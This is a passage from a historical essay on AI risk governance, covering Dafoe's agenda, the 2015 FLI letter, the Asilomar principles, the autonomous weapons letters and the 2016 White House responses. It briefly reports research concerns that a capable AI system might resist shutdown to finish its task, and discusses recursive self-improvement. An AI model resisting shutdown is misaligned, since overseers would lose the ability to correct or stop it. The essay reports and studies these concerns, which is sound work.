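Unlike most of these writers, Allan Dafoe was a specialist in international politics. He had studied the causes of war and peace before he started his group at Yale in 2016. He brought the work to FHI in 2017, and GovAI says it was an academic centre at Oxford from 2018.

CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* summarises a talk at the Stanford centre for international security. The speaker told other scholars that they would need to understand the technology, then the interests of the people and organisations competing over it, and then the options for governing it globally. He said the work would have to draw on all of social science as well as policy expertise.

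Dafoe was also trying to recruit people. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he advised newcomers to look over the research and find something that suited their background and interests, rather than hunt for the single most neglected problem. This is sensible advice for building an academic field, though a campaign would probably want its recruits to work on the same thing.

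### Twelve wishes and no addressee

Dafoe's first major collaboration with Bostrom also began in 2016. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence would arrive this century, and considered what good policy would then look like.

"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach" examines in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should move people's views, wherever those views start. It does not begin with an ideal society, because its conclusions are meant to be useful to people with different politics. The "vector field" in the title is the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point.

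Foreign aid is one of their examples. It makes little difference today whether a poor country gives away 0.1% of its income or nothing. But superintelligence might make a country so rich that 0.1% would provide everyone in the world with an excellent life. Even people who care only a little about foreigners should then want the country to give something.

They arrived at twelve desiderata, or desirable features, under four headings:

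| Heading | Desirable features |
| --- | --- |
| Efficiency | Rapid progress towards safe superintelligence; techniques that make AI behave as intended; drastic measures if a failure of global coordination would otherwise be catastrophic; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Benefits for everyone who bears the risk; a small share of resources for many different values; no needless upheaval in who has wealth and power |
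| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; fast decisions; rules that can adapt |

Some of these rest on concrete arguments. One is that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so in fairness she should share the benefits. Another is that digital minds could copy themselves quickly, so if a country gave each of them a vote, they might soon outnumber its human voters.

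But the list doesn't say who should do anything, so no government could fail to comply with it. The entry on safety, for example, begins "Techniques are developed", without saying by whom. Bostrom and colleagues left concrete proposals as "a task for further research" and thought such proposals would have to suit the powers and constraints of particular actors. Their nearest thing to a request is a footnote saying that policymakers should put more effort into existing problems of global coordination, partly for practice.

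The list is also less neutral than they hoped. The drastic measures might include intensive global surveillance or a single world authority. People who fear an all-powerful government more than they fear AI would reject that arrow, and they could reasonably say that accepting it means taking a political side.

### The research agenda

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (August 2018) set out a programme for the new field in just over fifty pages. Dafoe distinguished governance from AI safety, which deals with how to build AI. Governance concerns the institutions around AI, and whether the people who build and use it have the incentives, time and support to do so for the benefit of humanity.

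Dafoe divided the research into three parts and compared them to planning a city. Work on the technical landscape covers what AI can do, how fast it may improve and what it might take to make it safe, much as a planner needs to know the price and strength of steel. Work on AI politics covers the conflicting aims of governments, companies and the public, like those of a city's developers, residents and businesses. Research on ideal governance would produce the master plan. Dafoe described this last part as the least developed, both in his agenda and among people working on the subject.

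His main reason for doing the research was that leaders of governments and companies were already asking for advice, while scholars had hardly begun to study the problem. He asked readers to imagine a leading laboratory concluding, a year later, that a big push could produce superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, persuasion or strategy within 6 to 24 months. Nobody would know which abilities would come first, how to make them safe or what rules should apply. He wanted researchers to have useful answers before that happened.

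A second reason was that the right policy depends on facts nobody knew. Dafoe sorted opinions about the cost of safety into rough groups:

| View | Cost of making a system safe, compared with the cost of developing it |
| --- | --- |
| Easy | 1–10% |
| Medium | 10–100% |
| Hard or nearly impossible | More than 100% |

The world may need radical new institutions if safety takes a lot of resources and the first to finish gains enormous power, but it may manage without them if safety takes few resources and a small advantage over competitors isn't worth much. Someone who recommended a policy in 2018 would have been guessing which of these conditions held.

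Dafoe also worried about public opinion. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade Americans that the launch was unimportant. Within months the administration had reshaped American technology policy anyway. A similar shock over AI might lead to hasty rules, and Dafoe thought research could help policymakers respond better.

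These are good reasons to study AI policy urgently, but they don't show that recommendations had to wait until the research was finished. Dafoe didn't withhold them entirely. He described four kinds of international body. The weakest would set safety standards. A second would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, a third would enforce the rules itself, and the strongest would control the development of dangerous AI directly. He called the weakest "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible". That is a recommendation, but it doesn't specify which country should propose the agency or what standards the agency should set.

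In a footnote to the same passage, Dafoe cited Adler's 1992 article on the nuclear arms controllers, so he knew of a case in which experts had moved from abstract models to advising governments. He was discussing how such institutions might come about, and cited the case as history that researchers could learn from.

The lack of policy proposals did not last long. Slides from a talk by Dafoe (2019) have a fourth part, "Policy", which he defined as turning long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions". His own list of talks shows that he had spoken at a European Parliament hearing in October 2018, and to British parliamentarians and senior Canadian officials. Some of his colleagues had already made recommendations to policymakers in the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

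### Who paid

The money came largely from people who shared the advocates' concerns. In its annual report for 2019, GovAI thanked the Future of Life Institute, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and "especially" Open Philanthropy, but didn't say how much each gave. Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledged a grant from the European Research Council, so some of the money was public.

A few of the grant amounts are public. In 2015 FLI awarded Bostrom $1.5 million for a research centre on AI policy, most of the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in that round. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Yale about $300,000 for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. Two years later Open Philanthropy gave CSET more than 180 times as much.

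In 2019 the group was still small, with seven core researchers and sixteen affiliates and collaborators, but it no longer lacked people who wanted to study the subject. It received more than 250 applications for a new fellowship and took five people that summer.

### Whether to study first

Bad early advice can do lasting harm. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and countries that benefit from a flawed one will resist changing it. Hibbard's draft, for example, came from the advocates' own circle and would have required every powerful learning machine to pursue a goal that Yudkowsky thought would kill everyone. Bostrom and colleagues warned against "ill-conceived regulation being rushed through in haste". Officials may also ignore experts who have given them bad advice before.

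Research can change what people would ask for. Some American policymakers hoped export controls would preserve the country's lead in AI. In 2019 Jade Leung, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Dafoe studied the history of these controls and argued that they work poorly for technologies with both civilian and military uses unless governments apply them carefully. An advocate who didn't know this history might have called for export controls without that condition.

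On the other hand, research has no natural end, and governments that waited for scholars to settle its questions would wait a very long time. Dafoe's agenda has nine main topics, and a scholar could spend a career on any of them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, appeared sixteen years after Shulman's paper on arms control. Its contributors were still considering whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI, and whether AGI would change the nuclear balance.

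The summary of Dafoe's Stanford talk says that solutions are needed by "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". LessWrong's guide describes a related argument by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt that governments might act only after a Sputnik-like achievement made it obvious to everyone that AGI was possible. They thought human-level AI might follow before countries could finish negotiating a treaty. If so, somebody would have to start the negotiations before most people saw the need for them.

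Dafoe's agenda gives another reason not to wait. He wanted to put sound principles into institutions "today, when the stakes are relatively low", because agreement is easier before anyone knows who will win. For example, countries may be willing to share the wealth from AI while each still might end up poor. The likely winners become easier to identify with every year spent on research, so waiting makes agreement harder even if the research goes well.

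The ozone scientists also acted before they were certain, but they had a chemical to measure and a plausible account of how it did the damage. In 2018 the governance researchers had no dangerous machine to examine, and they disagreed about how one would work.

How long to wait before asking for a policy should depend on the policy. A world authority with a monopoly on advanced AI would be very hard to abolish if it turned out badly, so it makes sense to study the idea for a long time. A law that required large developers to report their safety tests, and that expired after five years unless renewed, would carry much less risk and would produce information that researchers needed. Governance researchers could have asked for such a law in 2016 without first working out the ideal government for a world with superintelligence.

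## Statements of principle, from the 2015 open letter to Asilomar

A statement of principles sets goals but leaves open how to reach them. It also usually omits who must act, how much they must do, and what happens if they don't. But a signed statement can show that hundreds of experts share a goal and can commit them to it in public, so anyone can later compare their conduct with what they signed. Research can't do this, though it can help an official judge which policies might work.

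While governance research was still getting started, AI risk advocates organised two statements that reached far beyond their own circle. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran both projects, an open letter in January 2015 and the Asilomar AI Principles in January 2017.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was less than a year old when it brought AI researchers, company founders, economists and lawyers to San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The aim, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), was to identify promising research directions. The organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission. This probably helped, since many AI professors would have been embarrassed to discuss superintelligence in front of a reporter.

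One session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", covered the advocates' own subject. Bostrom and Elon Musk gave talks, and Yudkowsky sat on a panel with Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Law was discussed on the last morning. The organisers asked how better legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers", and gave the example of self-driving cars that halved America's 32,000 annual traffic deaths but brought their makers 16,000 lawsuits. They also listed liability, criminal uses of AI and military systems, but their main example presented the law as an obstacle to a life-saving technology. No speaker or panellist on the published programme came from a government.

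### What the letter asked for

The open letter appeared within a week of the conference. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signers on 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, recommends only "expanded research" on making AI systems robust and beneficial. It does not contain the words "government", "regulation" or "policy", and it mentions law once, in a list of academic disciplines that could contribute. It refers only to "potential pitfalls" and does not mention extinction. The recommendation doesn't specify who should pay for the research or how much they should spend,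 so it fails the three-part test for a concrete request (an actor, an action and a check).

Hibbard and Yudkowsky both attended the conference and signed the letter. Twelve years earlier they had disagreed about almost everything in AI regulation, but neither had to concede anything to support more research. Adler's arms controllers had also agreed on a next step, but it was one for governments to negotiate.

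Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) treated policy as a set of questions for scholars in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, a longer document that accompanied the letter. They asked which policies were worth studying and how to judge them, and suggested criteria that included enforceability and "verifiability of compliance", but they didn't propose a policy of their own. On autonomous weapons, they asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban and whether a ban could work in practice. They also cited the law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission as an example of how governments might bring in expertise.

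The document treated the advocates' beliefs about how AI could cause harm with equal caution. It said that a capable system might resist shutdown so that it could finish its task, and that a program that rewrites itself would be hard to verify. But it also quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who had expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compared research on such risks to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down. A researcher who thought an intelligence explosion very unlikely could accept this argument and sign the letter.

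### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This is unusually direct evidence that a signed statement can change what someone does, but it isn't conclusive. Musk had spoken at the conference and already advised CSER, so he may not have needed much persuading.

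Most of the money was for technical work, and the rest was for research in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that FLI had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and would give them about $7 million over up to three years. That is roughly $2.3 million a year, more than FHI and MIRI together had spent in 2014. One team studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, and others tried to build programs that learn what people want by watching them. The Oxford-Cambridge policy centre was awarded $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* also lists $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control".

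Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the total because it thought the good proposals would cost more than Musk's budget for the round. In its account of the grant, it warned that any work in the field might draw attention to AI and make "counterproductive regulation" more likely, but it expected this grant to reduce that risk on balance. Yudkowsky's 2001 worry about clumsy lawmakers thus persisted among the research's funders, in a milder form that left room for good regulation.

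The grant programme's projects also somewhat under-represented deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which companies later used to build the most capable systems. Open Philanthropy noticed this gap, which may have arisen because strong applicants from leading institutions had dropped out over the small budgets.

### Ninety per cent agreement

The second conference took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 5 to 8 January 2017, after a workshop for the grant recipients. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists participants including Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's co-founder Larry Page, and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Dafoe also came. This time the policy panel included people with some experience of government. Jason Matheny came from IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies,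 and Irakli Beridze from a United Nations institute on crime and justice. The panel also included representatives of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the Asilomar principles. Before the conference, they collected views from existing reports on AI, condensed them into a draft list, and revised it substantially after surveying the participants. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported.

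With about a hundred people voting, eleven opponents could defeat a principle. This rule kept a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it also favoured broad wording. A proposal for a particular American agency to inspect AI laboratories, for example, would have lost the votes of people who disliked inspections, distrusted that agency or wanted an international body instead, even if nearly everyone agreed that laboratories should be safe.

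The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the principles and invited others to sign. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) shows 5,720 signatures. According to Wikipedia's *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, 1,797 of the signers, just under a third, were AI and robotics researchers. The signers included Hassabis, Musk and Stephen Hawking.

### The principles on states and the largest risks

Many of the 23 principles concern privacy, prosperity, transparency or other matters that don't depend on superintelligence. Seven bear most directly on governments or on catastrophe:

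| Principle | Aim | Who must act | What a check would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3. Science-policy link | "Constructive and healthy exchange" | AI researchers and policymakers | A test of whether an exchange is healthy |
| 5. Race avoidance | "Actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting" on safety standards | Teams developing AI | Agreed standards and access to the teams' work |
| 18. AI arms race | No arms race in "lethal autonomous weapons" | Unspecified | Definitions of the weapons and of a race |
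| 19. Capability caution | No "strong assumptions" about the upper limits of AI | "We" | Nothing suitable, since it concerns beliefs |
| 21. Risks | Planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact" | Unspecified | An agreed estimate of each risk |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | "Strict safety and control measures" | Unspecified | A list of measures and a way to detect self-improvement |
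| 23. Common good | Superintelligence only "for the benefit of all humanity" | Unspecified | Someone entitled to judge what benefits humanity |

None of them passes the three-part test. Race avoidance comes closest, since it identifies the actors and roughly what they should do. But in 2017 teams had no common safety standards to cut corners on, and the principle gives them no way to check whether others are cooperating. By the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a general promise to be careful won't hold unless the teams can verify it.

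Despite its broad title, the principle on an arms race covers only lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of a separate open letter in 2015. Two countries could race to build superintelligence, or use AI to plan wars and run cyberattacks, without violating it.

The principle on catastrophic risks covers the advocates' main concern and includes the word "existential". Yet its condition that efforts match "expected impact" lets people sign it even if they disagree widely about the risk and the policy it calls for. Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Given the 2017 world population of about 7.5 billion, someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% would expect 750 million deaths and might want emergency legislation, while someone who put it at one in a million would expect 7,500 and might think the existing research grants were enough.

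The capability caution principle shows most clearly how little a signature revealed about a signer's beliefs. The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed with it because he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But he told FLI that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, an idea he thought distracted people from job loss and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, who had surveyed responses to advanced AI with Kaj Sotala, supported the principle because he thought safety researchers should assume the worst case, as cryptographers do. Weld and Yampolskiy plainly didn't share the causal beliefs that Haas required members of an epistemic community to have in common.

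The principle on self-improving systems is the most strongly worded, using "must" where most of the others use "should". It applies to systems that could rapidly increase in quality or number. Yudkowsky had worried about such systems since 2001, and leading AI researchers now publicly accepted that they needed to be controlled. But the principle doesn't specify whether a company may decide for itself that its measures are strict, or whether a government should inspect them.

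The common good principle closely follows one that Bostrom had proposed in *Superintelligence*. It rules out developing superintelligence for "one state or organization", but any company can claim to meet it by saying that its products will benefit everyone, and any government can by saying that the world is safer if it wins. The principle would have had more force if it had included the profit-sharing promise that Bostrom suggested for companies, because an accountant could check whether a company had kept it.

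### California's endorsement

According to the Future of Life Institute, California unanimously adopted legislation in support of the principles on 30 August 2018. The measure was a resolution, which expresses the legislature's opinion and has no legal force. This may be part of the reason nobody voted against it.

Five years later, in June 2023, a California legislator proposed a second resolution supporting the 23 principles, which the state later adopted, according to *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. Legislators could choose what to emphasize in the principles. A California State Assembly committee analysis mentions the 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies, then turns to AI's potential to cure diseases and strengthen democracy, and describes the principles as a way to encourage helpful tools.

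California first imposed duties concerning catastrophic risk in 2025, with SB 53, seven years after the first resolution. The resolutions may have made legislators more familiar with the subject, but much else had happened by then, including the release of ChatGPT.

The principles also helped the Future of Life Institute (FLI) present itself to officials. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a letter to the United Nations, FLI introduced itself as the creator of "one of the earliest sets of AI governance tools" and said it had served as the civil society champion for AI in an earlier UN process. For Haas, experts' influence depends partly on whether officials recognise their authority, and a list signed by thousands of people is a useful credential even if no state implements it.

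### Vague, unenforced and invite-only

A litigation lawyer writing for Mind Matters (2021) objected to the wording of the principles and saw in them a trend towards "rule by experts" and centralised government power. The complaint about wording is fair, since the first principle, for instance, contrasts "undirected" intelligence with "beneficial" intelligence, although a machine can be carefully directed towards something harmful. The complaint about power is much weaker, because the principles give no expert or government authority over anyone. A vague text can still help experts gain influence if officials later rely on them to interpret it, but the power would first have to come from another source.

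The mix of people at the conference made it harder to set standards. In Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Patrick Lin, who attended, calls the work "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity", and says this made it much more difficult. Doctors and engineers can draw on professional bodies and long traditions when they write a code, but the people at Asilomar included economists, programmers, philosophers and an actor. The Future of Life Institute presented the list as the start of a discussion and invited readers to disagree politely. This is a good defence of a first draft, but it is less convincing when legislators are still endorsing the same 23 principles six years later.

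The lack of enforcement is a harder problem. Biologists had also met at Asilomar, in February 1975, to discuss combining DNA from different organisms. They matched types of experiment to levels of physical and biological containment, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned similar rules into guidelines that laboratories had to follow if they wanted its grants. The biologists had an advantage because that one agency paid for much of their research. In 2017 private companies were paying for much of the most advanced AI work. The AI researchers could still have asked public funders to impose conditions on the laboratories that depended on them, but the principles contain no such request.

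Critics could also question whom the 90% represented. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls its conferences "invite-only" in *Asilomar AI Principles*, and the sponsors included Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who were already worried about AI risk. The schedule lists one speaker from a Chinese company, Andrew Ng of Baidu. But FLI did not invite only people who agreed with it. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who criticised the harms of existing AI systems and founded the AI Now Institute later that year, both attended. Thousands of people who weren't at the conference also signed, though their signatures don't show how many others read the principles and declined.

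Many other organisations soon wrote their own principles. Jessica Fjeld led a comparison of such documents, *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In a 2020 interview with the Center, she described "such a convergence around general themes" among companies, governments and advocacy groups as a main finding. This agreement does not show that the principles changed anyone's conduct, and companies that publish the same promise may have copied it from one another.

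Some experimental evidence on conduct comes from a study of a professional code, not of AI principles. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 168 software developers and students a series of ethical dilemmas from working life, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. Those participants made much the same decisions as the rest. Answering a questionnaire is unlike running a company, and people might take more notice of a code they had helped to write, but the result doesn't support the hope that reading good principles is enough to change conduct.

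### Racing and self-improvement after 2017

Several people who went to Asilomar later led competing AI companies. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed FLI's open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI, under Altman, had gone further than the race avoidance principle in 2018, when it promised in its charter to stop competing with a careful project that was close to building AGI and to help it instead. All three companies have since raced to release more capable models.

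The principle requires only cooperation on safety, so competing doesn't in itself violate it. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to share safety practices, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. We can't tell from the principle whether this was enough to prevent corner-cutting, because it doesn't define the term. A company and its critics can therefore disagree about whether it has complied, with the company citing joint projects and the critics citing hurried releases.

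Self-improvement has also become a practical matter. In May 2025 Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that relied on the company's Gemini models, had made one important operation in training those models 23% faster and cut their total training time by 1%. The gain was small and a long way from a hard takeoff, but an AI system was helping to make its successors. Because engineers still directed the process, DeepMind could reasonably say that the principle on recursive self-improvement did not apply yet. The principle doesn't specify when it would begin to apply, which is the main thing a regulator would need to know.

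In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei signed, and so did Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, who had signed the Asilomar principles as an assistant professor at Berkeley. Their appeal is more specific than the race avoidance principle because it identifies a government and a task. It also suggests that they no longer expected voluntary cooperation between teams to be enough. They did not ask the government to slow development immediately, and the companies could go on competing while it considered the request.

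The Future of Life Institute later changed its position on superintelligence but kept some of the Asilomar wording. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 repeats that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The 2017 principles accepted the development of superintelligence for everyone's benefit, but the declaration includes a principle called "No Superintelligence Race". Six months earlier, the institute had called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this would be safe, and strong public support.

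## The first concrete requests to states

By the time of the Asilomar conference, AI risk advocates had been approaching governments for more than two years. Between 2014 and 2018 they wrote policy briefs, answered a White House questionnaire, gave evidence to British parliamentary committees and signed open letters about weapons. Few of these documents specify who should act, what they should do and how it would be checked, and those that do would not have restricted a company building general-purpose AI.

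### A brief about four technologies

In September 2014 seven researchers published the Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks*. They included Bostrom, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, and Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers who had helped start effective altruism. The brief covered synthetic biology, deliberate changes to the climate, advanced manufacturing at home, and artificial general intelligence.

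The authors estimated how much protection against such risks would be worth. The world economy produced about $70 trillion a year, so at a discount rate of 3% all future output was worth more than $2,000 trillion. People at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks had put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century above 10%, or roughly 0.1% a year. If a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of civilisation's value, insurance against it would be worth:

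0.001 × 0.1 × $2,000 trillion = $200 billion a year

The 10% is the least reliable number, because people who attend a conference on catastrophe probably worry about it more than most. But even a tenth of the result would be $20 billion a year, while the world spent about $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014.

The authors called the risks "under-regulated". Some of their proposals on biology were precise. They wanted governments to require DNA manufacturers to screen every order with software already on sale, verify their customers and keep records, all of which an inspector could check. For AI, they proposed that governments subsidise "safe virtual environments" so that developers would test new AI systems inside them by default. They gave no amount and did not define a safe environment, so a government could have complied with one small grant. They also wanted compulsory insurance for research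 institutes in "potentially dangerous areas", but did not say whether these included AI research.

The brief does not count as a concrete request to a state, mainly because it was not addressed to any particular one. Its proposals were for "a national government or intergovernmental agency", so no government had to answer. The researchers could reach officials when they wanted to. A companion paper, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies*, appeared in the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. They were vague about AI because they thought many of the risks were still too poorly understood for policies aimed at preventing a specific outcome.

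### The weapons letters

The next request was much clearer, and it came first from human rights and disarmament groups, which had started a campaign against "killer robots" in 2013. In April 2015, according to Human Rights Watch (2015), diplomats and military experts from more than 90 countries held their second meeting on such weapons in Geneva. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that lets states restrict particular kinds of arms. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told them that AI researchers were beginning to see autonomous weapons as a threat to the field's reputation.

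The Future of Life Institute (2015) released an open letter on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signers wanted "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers had signed, along with more than 17,000 other people, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

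The sentence asking for a ban doesn't specify who should impose it, but the context does. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) describes the text as a letter to the United Nations, and lists Russell, Musk, Hawking and CSER's co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price among the signers. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the purpose was to "help move the UN talks along". The request therefore counts as concrete, because it asked particular actors (the states in those talks) for a particular action (a ban), and anyone could check whether they had adopted one.

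It would have been harder to check whether a state was obeying the ban, because nobody had settled what "meaningful human control" meant. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigned on the issue, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2016) that the word "meaningful" was there to show that people still needed to debate and define the kind of control they wanted. A human is plainly in control when a commander picks one vehicle and a missile hits it, but this is much less clear when the commander releases a weapon that spends days searching a region for anything resembling a tank.

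The British government rejected the request. In November 2015 it told the other states in Geneva that it was "not convinced of the value of creating additional guidelines or legislation", because existing humanitarian law was enough. It also said that its own weapons would always be under human control, but did not specify how much control.

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the states taking part in the same talks. Walsh organised the letter, and Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman signed it. The letter now had an exact addressee, because the states had set up a group of government experts, whose first meeting had just fallen through because some countries had not paid their contributions. But the request was vaguer than before. The founders asked the states to find a way to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, although newspapers reported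 a call for a ban. A state could claim to be looking for such a way by attending meetings, so the letter fails the test. The experts met in November, and in 2019 the states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

### Whether the weapons campaign counts

If the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons counts as a request about AI risk, the advocates made their first concrete request in July of that year. Its organisers were AI risk advocates, and they had reasons to connect the two subjects. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race makes developers careless, and a military race could have the same effect. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI, who co-wrote the 2014 brief, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that letting machines decide to kill "may be a natural bright line", and that people should think carefully before crossing it. States that had agreed on one limit to AI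 might also find it easier to agree on another.

However, the public argument for the ban was about war. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay published a week after the letter, called for an international agreement to protect global security. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can accept that argument. When the committee's chair asked about general AI, Moyes replied that he had "no idea" how it would develop and that it was "quite a separate issue" from the weapons he worked on.

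The advocates' beliefs also give little reason to expect a ban on autonomous weapons to prevent human extinction. The AI in Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment could cause extinction without military drones, and a company could build it without violating a weapons treaty.

The campaign was therefore a policy agenda that AI risk advocates held, but it was not about AI risk. The case for it rested on beliefs about civilians, commanders and the law of war, not on the advocates' shared causal beliefs about AI. Even the nuclear arms controllers who preferred disarmament worked on the same danger as their colleagues, but a weapons ban addresses a different danger from the one AI risk advocates feared most.

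### What they told the White House

In June 2016 the American government asked the public for advice on AI, including its legal implications, its safety and the research it needed. Anyone could reply in up to 2,000 words, and the government received 161 responses, according to its National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). The replies, collected in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came from Facebook, a seminary in Budapest and a truck driver worried about losing work, among others. The request gave AI risk advocates a chance to tell the government what they wanted it to do.

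MIRI used most of its reply to explain technical research, such as how to design a system that has no incentive either to cause or to prevent its own shutdown. It then recommended "against broad regulatory interventions in this space", because experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and because AI could soon save lives. For the long term, it wanted policymakers to give developers incentives to cooperate rather than race, perhaps through international projects.

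Bostrom replied for FHI and for the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint project of Oxford and Cambridge. He thought regulation based on long-term concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable", because current systems were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society. This is surprising because the Future of Life Institute had funded the centre to develop policies "to be enacted by governments, industry leaders, and others", according to *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar 2016). In the 2014 brief, Bostrom and his co-authors had also complained of too little regulation, though even there they had suggested waiting before acting against specific outcomes.

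Other people, some of whom did not share the advocates' fears, were more willing to consider rules:

| Respondent | Main requests | Position on rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | More technical safety research; later, incentives for developers to cooperate | Against broad regulation |
| FHI (Bostrom) | Money for safety research; officials should consult groups that study the risks | Against regulation based on long-term concerns |
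| Future of Life Institute (Richard Mallah) | At least 5% of AI funding for safety and related work; support for agreements on autonomous weapons | Policies to encourage cooperation; limits on weapons |
| Bill Hibbard | Compulsory transparency about what advanced AI is for and how it works | For |
| DeepMind | Support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | For a weapons ban |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | Money for AI safety engineering; model laws on responsibility for AI decisions | For gradual rules that vary by use |
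| Boeing (Manuel Beltran) | Tests and licences for AI systems, as for human drivers | For |

The association told the government that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence, but it also suggested that officials consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. Beltran thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". The association and an aircraft manufacturer were thus both more open to new rules than the institute Yudkowsky had founded.

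The advocates' preference for research was useful to opponents of regulation. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, urged regulators to "stand down for the time being". He also quoted the Future of Life Institute's view that the best approach was to support safety research, not to impede the technology.

Mallah's reply contains nearly the same sentence as MIRI's about encouraging developers to work together, so the two groups had probably shared drafts or used a common source. But he left out MIRI's recommendation against regulation and added a request that at least 5% of AI funding go to robustness, interpretability, the alignment of AI with human values, and safety. The request was concrete, because he addressed it to the federal government and to philanthropies, and anyone with their budgets could calculate the share. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified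 AI research in 2015, and 5% of that is $55 million, more than eight times what the whole field of AI safety spent in 2016. However, the definition was so loose that an agency might have reached 5% by relabelling its existing work on reliable software.

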